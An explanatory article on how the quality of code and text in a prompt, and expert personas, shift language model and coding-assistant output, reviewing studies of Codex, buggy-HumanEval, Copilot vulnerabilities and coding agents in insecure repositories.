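# How context quality and expert personas affect language model performance

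## Why a text predictor matches the quality of what it reads

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and their answers depend heavily on the text people give them. One common piece of advice is therefore to supply good material, such as working code, correct examples or a conversation free of mistakes. Another is to tell the model that it is an expert, with a line such as "You are an experienced physicist". Both are based on the same idea about how these models work, but experiments support the first far better than the second.

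### Prediction, training and context

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the standard definition of a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of existing text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. This process, called next-token prediction, rewards truth and working code only where they make the text easier to predict.

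A model with only this training is called a base model. Companies turn base models into assistants by training them further on instructions paired with good replies, on human judgements of which reply is better, or on problems whose answers a program can check. The result is called a post-trained model, which is the kind nearly all users interact with.

The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, files, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. Developers often start it with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. For example, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, the system prompt "You are {persona}." It tested 22 different characters and had each one summarise the same 30 news articles. Only the context changed, not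 the weights. Changing a model's predictions this way is called conditioning.

The usual measure of code quality is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which a single sampled program passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied it to OpenAI's code model Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Because sampling is random, they drew 200 programs per problem and calculated pass@1 as the fraction that passed, averaged over the problems. On three example problems in the paper, a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex's pass@1 was 28.8%, but when it had 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed on 70.2% of them. Later models score far higher on both measures, but the gap between Codex's two scores shows that a model's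 typical output can be much worse than its best.

### Careless work follows careless work

Suppose a Python file contains three functions, each with a small bug, and breaks off at the start of a fourth. A base model has to predict what would come next in such a file, and whoever wrote the first three functions probably makes mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model must predict reasoning errors and misinformation just as well as valid arguments to reach a low loss on human text, and that buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code in the training data. Chen and colleagues likewise expected Codex to "complete confused code with confused code" regardless of whether it could do better, and the results of their test with buggy prompts matched that expectation.

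Both papers largely assume the pattern in human code. Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) tested a similar pattern in *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*. Technical debt is code that works for now but makes later changes harder. They built small software systems, injected debt into half of them, and asked 29 developers to extend the systems. Developers who worked in the indebted versions more often rewrote logic they could have reused, chose less descriptive variable names, and introduced more of the flaws that the code checker SonarQube detects. The study found no significant effect on documentation, task completion or time taken. The sample was small and rather junior, and came largely from the researchers' own networks around Gothenburg. The flaws also concern how easy the code is to maintain, not whether it gives wrong answers.

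The experiment showed that the surrounding code itself made programmers' work worse, an effect that dividing programmers into good and bad would miss. The cause hardly matters for a text predictor, because earlier code helps to predict later code whether the flaws come from a bad programmer or a bad repository. Levén and colleagues also cite field work by Tufano and colleagues, who found that the flaws developers add as a project evolves usually appear close to existing ones.

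### A mixture of authors

This reasoning can take the form of an equation. Imagine that every document has an author of some type, and that the predictor has to work out the type from the text:

**p(next | context) = Σ over author types of p(next | type, context) × p(type | context)**

The left side of the equation is the forecast. The first factor on the right is the probability that an author of a given type would write this continuation after the text so far. The second is the probability that the author is of that type, given the same text. It is calculated with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the type's share of all authors by the probability that such an author would have written the text, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all types sum to one. The equation follows from ordinary probability theory and holds for any division of authors into types. The empirical claim is that trained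 networks behave roughly as if they computed it.

Suppose there are two equally common types of author. Careful authors put a bug in 10% of their functions, and careless authors in 50%. Given the author's type, bugs in different functions are independent. With no context, the predictor gives each type a weight of 0.5, so it predicts a bug in the next function with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30.

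Now suppose the context contains three buggy functions. A careful author writes three in a row with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and a careless one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The two types are equally common, so their shares cancel, and the probability that the author is careless is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.001) = 0.992. The probability that the next function is buggy is then 0.992 × 0.50 + 0.008 × 0.10, or about 50%.

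The careful author writes three clean functions with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the careless one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The weight on the careful author is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.854, and the forecast is 0.854 × 0.10 + 0.146 × 0.50, or about 16%.

| Functions in the context | Weight on "careless" | Forecast bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| One buggy | 83% | 43% |
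| Three buggy | 99% | 50% |
| One clean | 36% | 24% |
| Three clean | 15% | 16% |
| One buggy, three clean | 46% | 28% |

A buggy function is stronger evidence about the author than a clean one. Each buggy function multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 5, while each clean one multiplies the odds that the author is careful by only 1.8, so it takes almost three clean functions to offset one buggy one. The predicted chance of a bug never drops below 10%, however much clean code the context holds, because even careful authors write bugs at that rate.

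Training pushes a model towards these numbers because they minimize its expected loss. After three buggy functions, the true chance of another bug is 50%, and a predictor that gives this probability has an expected loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The loss rises to 0.78 if the predictor ignores the context and stays at 30%, and to 1.20 if it continues as a careful author would, at 10%.

### Evidence that models infer an author

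The two types are a fiction, and the equation describes a network's behaviour without implying that the network stores a list of authors. Several lines of work suggest that it describes this behaviour well.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, with "concept" in place of "author type", to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its context while its weights stay fixed. Xie and colleagues argue that because a biography stays a biography throughout, a good predictor must work out early what kind of document it is continuing, and that the same inference later identifies the task behind a set of examples. They proved a version of this for text that comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states. As examples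 accumulate, the weight on every wrong concept approaches zero, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. In the bug example, the odds of a careful author shrink in the same way, to 1 to 5ⁿ after n buggy functions.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text containing five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the context. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when the examples used concepts absent from the training text. In this setting at least, a network learns to tell sources apart only if its training data mixes them, and it recognises only the kinds in that data. One result fits the theory less well. Reordering a set of four examples changed the trained networks' accuracy by 10–40%, whereas the order of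 the functions in the bug example doesn't affect the product, so real networks approximate the equation at best. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extended the Bayesian account from toy domains to large models.

Andreas extended the argument from concepts and tasks to authors, using an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single writer whose type was not labeled. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the type of writer from the network's internal activity. Using the activity at the fifth token, the probe was 98% accurate. The link was also causal, since when Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of the propositions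 it produced were of that type. He points to a similar result on real text by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a reviewer was pleased or annoyed. Forcing that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Andreas's last case, on truthfulness, uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Lin and colleagues, who created it, found that a large model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully after a neutral prompt, 58% after a prompt that attributed careful answers to a "Professor Smith", and below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. However, the professor prompt included truthful sample answers as well as a description of the author, so the result doesn't show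 how much the title of professor contributed and how much the examples did. Andreas cautions that the experiments he collects cover only a narrow range of an author's beliefs and aims, and that models often fail to stay coherent.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, represents truthfulness as a trait that authors share across subjects. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity as it read a TruthfulQA question, before it answered. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. That is better than chance but far from reliable, and the probe may have picked up on the question's style or a false assumption in it. The researchers then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers and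 tested it on factually unrelated questions. Truthful responses rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut them to 10%, and training on two ordinary question-answering datasets brought no improvement. On a second set of misconceptions, the gain was small, from 54% to 59%, and within the margin of error. Some of the large gain on TruthfulQA may also come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct there.

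Joshi and colleagues' cleanest evidence comes from artificial arithmetic. They invented operators with a true and a false meaning, and agents who mostly used one or the other. Small networks trained on this data predicted that a truthful agent would also be truthful with an operator they had never seen that agent use, but only when the data contained a recognisable group of agents who were truthful on all operators. In one of these networks, a probe could recover the true answer 93% of the time even when the network was continuing the text of an agent who nearly always gave the false one (48% for an unrelated control answer). The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. If larger models work the same way, a poor answer to a poorly written prompt is only weak evidence that the model lacks a better one.

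### Copying as a rival explanation

A model could also match the quality of its context by repeating what is there, without inferring anything about an author. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks in which the examples had systematically swapped labels, so that every item about sport, for example, was labelled "animal". With 40 such examples, the base model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct ones. On tasks with several labels, its answers shifted towards the particular wrong label that the examples had taught, rather than becoming random.

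Halawi and colleagues then examined the model's provisional answer at each layer. Correct and swapped examples led to similar answers until about layer 13, then the answers diverged. Switching off everything past layer 16 raised average accuracy on the swapped prompts from 37% to 48%. The researchers traced part of the damage to attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier tokens. Certain heads in late layers pick up the labels of similar examples and make those labels more likely. Disabling five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between good and bad prompts across 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a related circuit that carries forward an operation, such as adding one to every answer, rather than a word.

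The author mixture can be defended by treating a consistent mislabeller as another type of author and these heads as the way the network does the inference. That defence is fair, since the equation describes behaviour and the heads are machinery, but a theory is hard to refute if any pattern can count as an author. The two accounts do make different predictions about new kinds of error. Simple copying spreads the error already in the context, whereas author inference predicts that off-by-one errors in three functions will also make an unrelated mistake more likely in the fourth. The TruthfulQA results favour author inference, because the content of the prompts had no bearing on the test questions. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that 20 truthful examples in the context made Alpaca substantially more truthful on other topics. Halawi's results with swapped labels favour copying. Large models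 very probably do both, in proportions that vary with the task.

### What post-training should change

The argument so far applies most directly to base models. Post-training rewards competent answers, and in terms of the equation it might do so in two ways.

It might raise the share of careful authors that the model assumes before it has any context, which would delay the effect of bad context but not prevent it. If that share is 99% in the bug example, the forecast starts at about 10%. Three buggy functions then raise the forecast to 32%, compared with 50% for the base model after the same three, and five raise it to 49%.

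Alternatively, post-training might stop the inferred author from affecting the output, so that the model writes as a careful author even when the context points to a careless one. The forecast would then stay at 10% no matter how many bugs came before. Joshi and colleagues interpret their own result this way, suggesting that after truthful training the model maps any persona it infers onto the truthful one. Testing models on long contexts full of errors should distinguish the two possibilities.

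According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah published in 2026, models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then shapes one of them, the Assistant, by promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective ones. On this view, the model still simulates a character after post-training, which is a reason to expect quality matching to be weaker in assistants but not to disappear.

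The older measurements are mixed. In the study by Halawi and colleagues, instruction-tuned versions of three models still gave better answers to mislabelled prompts when their late layers were switched off. In one of the tasks that McKenzie and colleagues collected, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error. Larger models tended to correct the error, and this tendency grew more strongly with size in two post-trained series. The task counts a correction as a failure to follow instructions, but a weaker pull towards the quality of the context would also produce corrections. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on their assistants. *The persona selection model* leaves open how far models remain persona-like as the share of reinforcement learning grows.

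## Code models after buggy prompts

In 2021 OpenAI ran an experiment on Codex that was very close to the three-bug example. Chen and colleagues had made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 GB of Python files from public GitHub repositories. Codex was still trained to predict the next token, so it counts as a base model, and its training data contained a lot of bad code.

### The 2021 Codex experiment

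The researchers used 158 HumanEval problems, each with a correct solution and a docstring, the written description at the top of a function. For the first 30 problems in alphabetical order, they wrote another solution with one subtle bug. They aimed for mistakes that are common on GitHub, such as an off-by-one count or a mistyped character, and that often produce a wrong answer without an error message. For example, one function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence. The buggy version has an `s` where it needs an `i`, so for each word, it sorts the letters of the whole sentence instead.

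Each test prompt ended with the docstring of a problem for Codex to solve. The researchers placed three other problems before it, drawn at random from the set of 30, either all with correct solutions or all with buggy ones. Another version had no examples. They also added a comment before the final docstring in some prompts, telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". They sampled programs at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable continuation.

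A small pair of prompts illustrates the design, with one example function instead of three. This is the clean prompt:

```python
def total_up_to(n):
    """Return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n."""
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

def longest_word(words):
    """Return the longest word in a list of words."""
```

The buggy prompt leaves out the `+ 1`:

```python
def total_up_to(n):
    """Return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n."""
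    return sum(range(1, n))

def longest_word(words):
    """Return the longest word in a list of words."""
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the buggy `total_up_to` returns 6 instead of 10 for the sum up to 4. The task, `longest_word`, is the same in both prompts. It doesn't call `total_up_to` or involve adding numbers, so a model that attended only to the task would do equally well on both.

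Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. Adding an instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap only a little. Correct examples also clearly raised the pass rate compared with no examples. The gap between correct and buggy examples was wider in larger models.

Comparing correct with buggy examples isolates the effect of the bugs, because the prompts have the same form, draw on the same problems, and differ only in whether the code works. The comparison with no examples is harder to interpret, since three solved problems also show the model what an answer should look like. Chen and colleagues call the result misalignment because Codex could evidently do better. They doubt that it did worse just because the input was unfamiliar, since GitHub is full of buggy code.

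Copying cannot easily explain the result. Most of the bugs make sense only inside their own function. A misplaced `s` in a sorting routine, for example, gives a model little to copy into an unrelated function. This favours the explanation that the model infers a careless author. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had checked whether the new mistakes differed in kind from those in the examples.

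The weak effect of the instruction also makes sense for a pure text predictor. Codex was not trained to follow instructions, so a comment asking for correct code could help only to the extent that better code follows such comments on GitHub. Careless programmers want their code to be correct too, so the comment is much weaker evidence about what comes next than three buggy functions are.

### Irrelevant code that the model copies

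Other prompts do produce plain copying. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, put an unrelated function before each HumanEval problem. The function combined another problem's description with a single useless line of code, such as `return False` or `pass`, which does nothing in Python. A slightly later version of Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without this addition and between 2.4% and 10.6% with it, depending on the line. With the addition, an average of 81% of its answers contained the useless line word for word, compared with 4.5% for the original prompts. CodeGen, a code model from Salesforce, behaved much the same way.

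The correct examples in the 2021 experiment raised the pass rate, even though they were just as unrelated to the task as the extra function in Jones and Steinhardt's test. Unrelated code is therefore not harmful in itself. The extra function did harm because the model repeated its contents.

They also tried functions closer to the task, each with the opening lines of a correct solution followed by a loop that only printed the inputs. When the prompt included at least one line of the real solution, Codex reused the first line of that loop in 32% to 61% of its answers. In some of these answers, it still built a correct program around the copied line.

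### Larger models and newer models

Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, as models grew. McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did. Only the gap between a model's performance after clean examples and after buggy ones grew with size. They classify this widening gap as "unwanted imitation", along with the tendency of larger models to repeat common misconceptions. The larger models of the time gave fewer correct answers to questions designed to trigger misconceptions, but a programmer with a buggy file was still better off with the larger Codex.

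The widening gap could mean that larger models are better at picking up signs of a careless author. It could also arise because weaker models have fewer successes to lose. With no examples in the prompt, the Codex model with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) solved 13.2% of HumanEval, and the one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made every model lose a fifth of its successes, the small model's score would fall by 2.6 percentage points and the large one's by 5.8, even though both were equally sensitive to context. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more sensitive.

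McKenzie and colleagues thought the trend for this kind of failure was hard to predict. Larger models might learn when to give more weight to the prompt than to patterns from their training data, or they might reproduce those patterns more faithfully. The Codex experiment is five years old, and its largest model had 12 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. The experiment shows that the effect existed in such models, but not how large it is in current ones.

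*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) describes a test of two post-trained models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Each had to write a function that computes a polynomial, using a prompt that supplied several blocks of helper code, some with subtle bugs. Performance dropped sharply when even a small share of the helper code was wrong, then levelled off once most of it was wrong. The worked example with careful and careless authors produces a similar curve, in which the first buggy function raises the forecast bug rate by more than the next two together.

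The similarity is suggestive, but helper code is meant to be used. A model that builds on a broken helper will produce a wrong answer however carefully it writes its own part. The test therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the model writing worse code and how much came from its reliance on the helper. It does show that post-training of that period left models vulnerable to bad code in the prompt.

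### When the bug is in the code to be completed

The largest drops in this literature come from putting the bug inside the function that the model has to finish, as Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They took correct HumanEval solutions and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as plus with minus. They kept only the changes that made the program fail a test, then cut the program off somewhere after the change. The resulting dataset, buggy-HumanEval, has 1,896 unfinished functions. For comparison, they cut the unaltered solution at the same line.

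One of these functions has to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct solution adds each transaction to the balance, but the altered one subtracts it. The natural way to finish the function is to return "true" if the balance is negative. That works in the original code, but after the altered line it reports an overdraft for a customer who has only paid money in.

The table gives pass@1 on buggy-HumanEval for two sizes of CodeGen and two of InCoder, a model from the same period that can also fill gaps in the middle of a file.

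| What the model worked from | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B | InCoder 1B | InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct unfinished code | 43.0% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| The same code with one operator changed | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| The description only, with the unfinished code deleted | 4.7% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Changed code, with the most suspicious line rewritten first | 14.1% | 24.9% | 9.1% | 16.4% |
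| Changed code, with a repair program run on the result | 22.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% | 25.2% |

In buggy-HumanEval, a single wrong operator cut the pass rate from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. This effect is far larger than the one in the Codex experiment, but it mostly measures how well a model can work around a bug it cannot edit. The buggy functions in the Codex experiment were finished and separate, so the model could still write a correct answer below them. In buggy-HumanEval, the bug is part of the answer, and the model can only add text after it. To pass the tests, the model has to notice the mistake and write an ending that compensates for it, which Dinh and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult or even impossible. An expert programmer with the same restriction would also fail many of these problems.

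The researchers also read through samples from the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen. In 90% of the instances, they found that the model failed to react to the bug and that its common completions were the same as for the correct code. It often wrote a good ending for the original program instead of the buggy one it was given. Quality matching would produce a worse ending after a bug, but the main failure here was that the bug had too little effect on what the model wrote.

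The last two rows of the table support this reading: pass rates rose several times over when a program could change the existing lines. On correct unfinished code, however, rewriting the most suspicious line lowered the pass rate of the larger CodeGen from 54.9% to 49.6%, and running the repair program afterwards lowered it to 27.7%.

Dinh and colleagues repeated the test with real mistakes, using rejected and accepted coding contest submissions from the same person. Pass@1 fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%. The best remedy was to delete nearly all of the unfinished code and start again from the description, but this raised the rate only to 2.9–8.6%. All of these figures come from models released in 2022 that could not go back and edit a line, so they apply mainly to tools that only append text.

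### Real bugs that models reproduce

Other studies use bugs from the history of real projects. For *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used bugs that a programmer can fix by changing a single statement. These occur about once in every 1,600 lines of the Java projects they were collected from. The researchers gave each model the code that preceded the faulty statement, had it continue, and checked whether the output matched the original bug or the later fix.

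Across 16,899 cases, the largest Codex model reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the correction 2,267 times, or almost two bugs per correction. The other models produced 1.3 to 2.1 bugs per correction. Most of the remaining Codex completions matched neither. The researchers checked a sample of 401 of these by hand and judged 90% to be wrong.

The collection contains only places where a human went wrong, so this ratio is not an error rate for ordinary programming. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard set of faults in open-source Java projects, and matched each faulty line with a correct line of the same type, from the same file where possible. GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 12% of the places with a historical bug and in 30% of the ordinary places. Averaged over seven models, completions close to the correction and completions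 close to the bug were about equally common, at 151 and 149. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, showed the same balance. Guo and colleagues judged closeness by comparing text, without running the programs, but their labels agreed with those of human judges in 84% of cases.

Their control also limits what the study can show about context quality. Two lines from the same file usually have similar code around them, written to a similar standard, yet the models did much worse on one than on the other. That difference has to come mainly from the line itself. Either the line is hard to get right, or the faulty version was in the model's training data.

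### Memorised bugs

Defects4J and the collection of one-line bugs both come from public repositories, so a model may have memorised the faulty files. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that memorisation strongly affects some models. When GPT-4o's completion was closer to the bug than to the correction, it was identical to the bug 83% of the time. For Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, the share was 15%. The researchers then tested a second collection, with faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o's share dropped to 21%, while Gemma's was 19%. The two collections differ in more than age, but memorisation would explain why the share fell so far for GPT-4o and not for Gemma.

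In *Model See, Model Do?*, published in January 2026, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues searched training data for the same 16,899 one-line bugs and their corrections. They chose models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code, and searched it using a compact index designed to check whether a piece of text occurs in a very large dataset. For 67% of the pairs, neither the bug nor its correction appeared there. Both appeared for 13%, only the correction for 14%, and only the bug for 7%.

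The models then wrote five continuations for each case. In every group, including the pairs absent from the training data, they reproduced the bug much more often than the correction. They reproduced the bug even more often when only the bug had been in the data, but wrote the correction only slightly more often, or no more often, when only the correction had been there.

Memorisation therefore makes the problem worse, but it isn't the only cause. Many of these bugs are probably easy mistakes to make at that point in a file. A programmer made them, and testing and review missed them, so a model that predicts what programmers write will tend to make them too. The model may also be matching the quality of the earlier code, but a study that leaves that code unchanged cannot detect this.

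Jesse and colleagues found that the bugs Codex reproduced had survived for a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project) before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the correction instead. They took this as a sign that such bugs may be slow to fix. In their training-data search, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that bugs present in the data without their correction had lasted 14,152 commits on average, compared with 4,735 when neither version was present. A bug that stays in a project longer has more chance to end up in training data, so memorisation may partly explain the pattern in Codex.

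### Why a model can favour the fix and write the bug

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the buggy and corrected versions of each line. One measure scores each line by its least probable token. By this measure, the models favoured the correction in 76% to 79% of the pairs missing from the training data, and in 77% to 79% of the pairs where only the bug had been present. Yet the same models wrote the bug more often than the correction. The researchers conclude that the models have learned that the correction should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

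This is less paradoxical than it seems, because under plain sampling the probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, not the probability of its least likely token. Suppose the buggy line has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the corrected line has three with probabilities of 0.4 each. The least likely token in the corrected line is more probable than the one in the buggy line (0.4 against 0.2). But the model writes the buggy line with probability 0.162 and the corrected line with probability 0.064, so the bug appears about two and a half times as often.

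Perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a line, is closer to what sampling does. By this measure, the preference for the correction was much weaker: models favoured it in 56% to 58% of the pairs absent from the training data. When only the bug had been in the data, two of the three models for which the paper reports perplexity favoured the bug. Length may explain part of the remaining tendency to produce bugs, since corrections tend to be longer and each additional token is another chance to depart from the exact text.

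The minimum could still help a tool choose between two candidate lines. But it doesn't show that the model held back a correct line it would otherwise have written, so it is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the Codex experiment, where the same model solved more problems when the examples were correct.

### Comments as a change of context

Jesse and colleagues did change the context in one part of their study. They used a separate model to generate a short comment on the code around the faulty statement and added it to the prompt. Every model then produced fewer bugs per correction, with the ratio for the largest Codex model falling from 1.96 to 1.03.

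The number of bugs fell by 10% to 18% in CodeGen and in PolyCoder, another open code model, but rose by 20% in the largest Codex model, from 4,452 to 5,329. Corrections in that Codex model rose by 127%, from 2,267 to 5,149. The comment made Codex much more likely to match one of the two known versions, and most of the additional matches were correct. A plain comment asking the model to fix bugs had a similar but weaker effect, with a ratio of 1.29 and 6,228 reproduced bugs.

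For PolyCoder and CodeGen, the content of the comments mattered more than their presence. The model that wrote the original comments had read the corrected statement, so its comments could give away part of the answer. When Jesse and colleagues repeated the test with comments generated from the buggy statement, the ratio of bugs to corrections became 13% to 19% worse in these two models. This weakens an explanation close to one they suggest, that well-commented code leads the model to expect a careful author.

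Codex still improved when the comments described the wrong code. It wrote 71% more corrections, and its ratio of reproduced bugs to corrections fell from 1.96 to about 1.56. Information about the answer can't easily explain this improvement, so comments may help by signaling careful work. They may also just indicate what the next statement is about, since reproduced bugs rose by 36% in the same test. Programmers who comment code before finishing it don't have the corrected line to work from, and they usually don't have a description of the bug either, so the benefit for Codex users at the time was probably between the two results.

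## Coding assistants and agents in insecure code bases

In the experiment with buggy examples, Codex was a base model prompted with a few functions. A coding agent is a post-trained model that can open files, edit them and run commands, so it gathers much of its own context from the project it works on. Most research on how bad code affects such tools is about vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerable program can work correctly for ordinary users, so the usual tests don't reveal the problem.

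SQL injection is the standard example. These two lines of Python both remove an email address from a database:

```python
# Vulnerable
db.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Safe
db.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The vulnerable line inserts the user's input directly into the command, so an attacker can change what the command does. The safe line uses a parameterised query, which treats the address only as data.

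### Small changes to Copilot's prompt

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on descendants of Codex. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. For one task, unsubscribing an email address, they varied the prompt in 16 ways and requested 25 completions of each version. The table shows some of the results, excluding invalid programs.

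| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Names Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular Python library, as the author | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Names Hammond Pearce, the study's lead author, as the author | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Asks for the task "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Adds a note that an SQL injection flaw has been fixed | 12 of 25 | 48% |
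| Misspells words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Adds a secure database function | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Adds a vulnerable database function | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The researchers had guessed that Petrov's name would help, because so many people use his code that someone has probably checked it for security errors. The result fits that guess, but the samples are too small to confirm it. Across the 15 prompts without an added function, 36% of programs were vulnerable. If all 15 had a true rate of 36%, at least one would still come out as low as Petrov's about three times in ten. The unchanged prompt may also have produced fewer vulnerable programs than usual by chance, which would make most of the other changes look harmful. Pearce and colleagues warn that they may have too few samples for statistical conclusions.

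But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two added functions, 0 of 18 versus 17 of 18. Naming an author, which resembles an expert persona, had at most a modest effect, while one example of database code almost determined the outcome. The example also showed Copilot how to write a query, so this test can't distinguish copying from inferring that the author was careless.

### Deleted code that still has an effect

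Later assistants wrote safer code on average. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a replication in which the share of vulnerable Python suggestions from Copilot had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues' own experiment shows context still mattered. They took 1,000 Python files, cut a defective passage out of each, and pasted it back nearby as a comment, which Python ignores. Copilot and another assistant, Cursor, then filled the gap using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comment raised the number of defects by 21% to 25% on average, and by up to 58% depending on its position. Defect-free comments of the same length always led to fewer defects than the defective ones.

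Here the comment contained the code that had previously filled the gap, so the assistants may have treated it as a draft of the answer. Even with the second half of the comment deleted, defects rose by 10% to 32% on average. The assistants must therefore have completed the flawed pattern in some cases, since they could no longer copy all of it.

The researchers also told the assistants to ignore commented-out code, which cut the total number of defects by 5% to 22%. These percentages understate the effect, because the assistants produced many defects even without commented-out code. The instruction removed 23% to 55% of the additional defects that appeared with commented-out code in three of the four combinations of assistant and model, and all of them in the fourth, GPT-4o in Cursor.

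Some editors also suggest a developer's next change based on recent ones. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) filled the edit history with unsafe SQL queries, built by joining strings, while the code at the cursor used safe queries. Cursor suggested unsafe code in 8 of 10 cases, Copilot and Trae in 7 each, and Zed in none. There was no matching test with safe histories, so these figures don't show how much of the problem the history caused. Even with no bad example in the context, the same tools made insecure suggestions 40% to 90% of the time in a cryptography test.

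In another of their tests, a developer types a password into the code and then deletes it. The four editors suggested putting the password back in 70% to 100% of cases. Copying from the edit history explains this result better than an inference about the author's quality does. Deleting a password is what a careful programmer does, so a model that inferred the author's quality should have become less likely to suggest the password.

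### Agents that read the whole repository

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, is the most direct test of current agents. They gave agents identical tasks in different versions of the same repository (a project's collection of files). In one version, existing code similar to the task was secure, and in another it was insecure. Where possible, they added a version with no related code.

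Their score is the share of an agent's programs that work and resist every attack in the test. Write S(secure), S(insecure) and S(absent) for the score in each version. They define two effects:

- Vulnerabilities propagate if S(insecure) < S(absent) or S(insecure) < S(secure).
- Agents adopt secure patterns if S(secure) > S(absent).

Because of the "or" in its definition, propagation includes cases where insecure code does no harm. Suppose an agent scores 60% with no related code, 60% with insecure code and 70% with secure code. This counts as propagation, even though the agent does no worse with insecure code than with none. Separating the harm from insecure code from the help from secure code requires S(absent).

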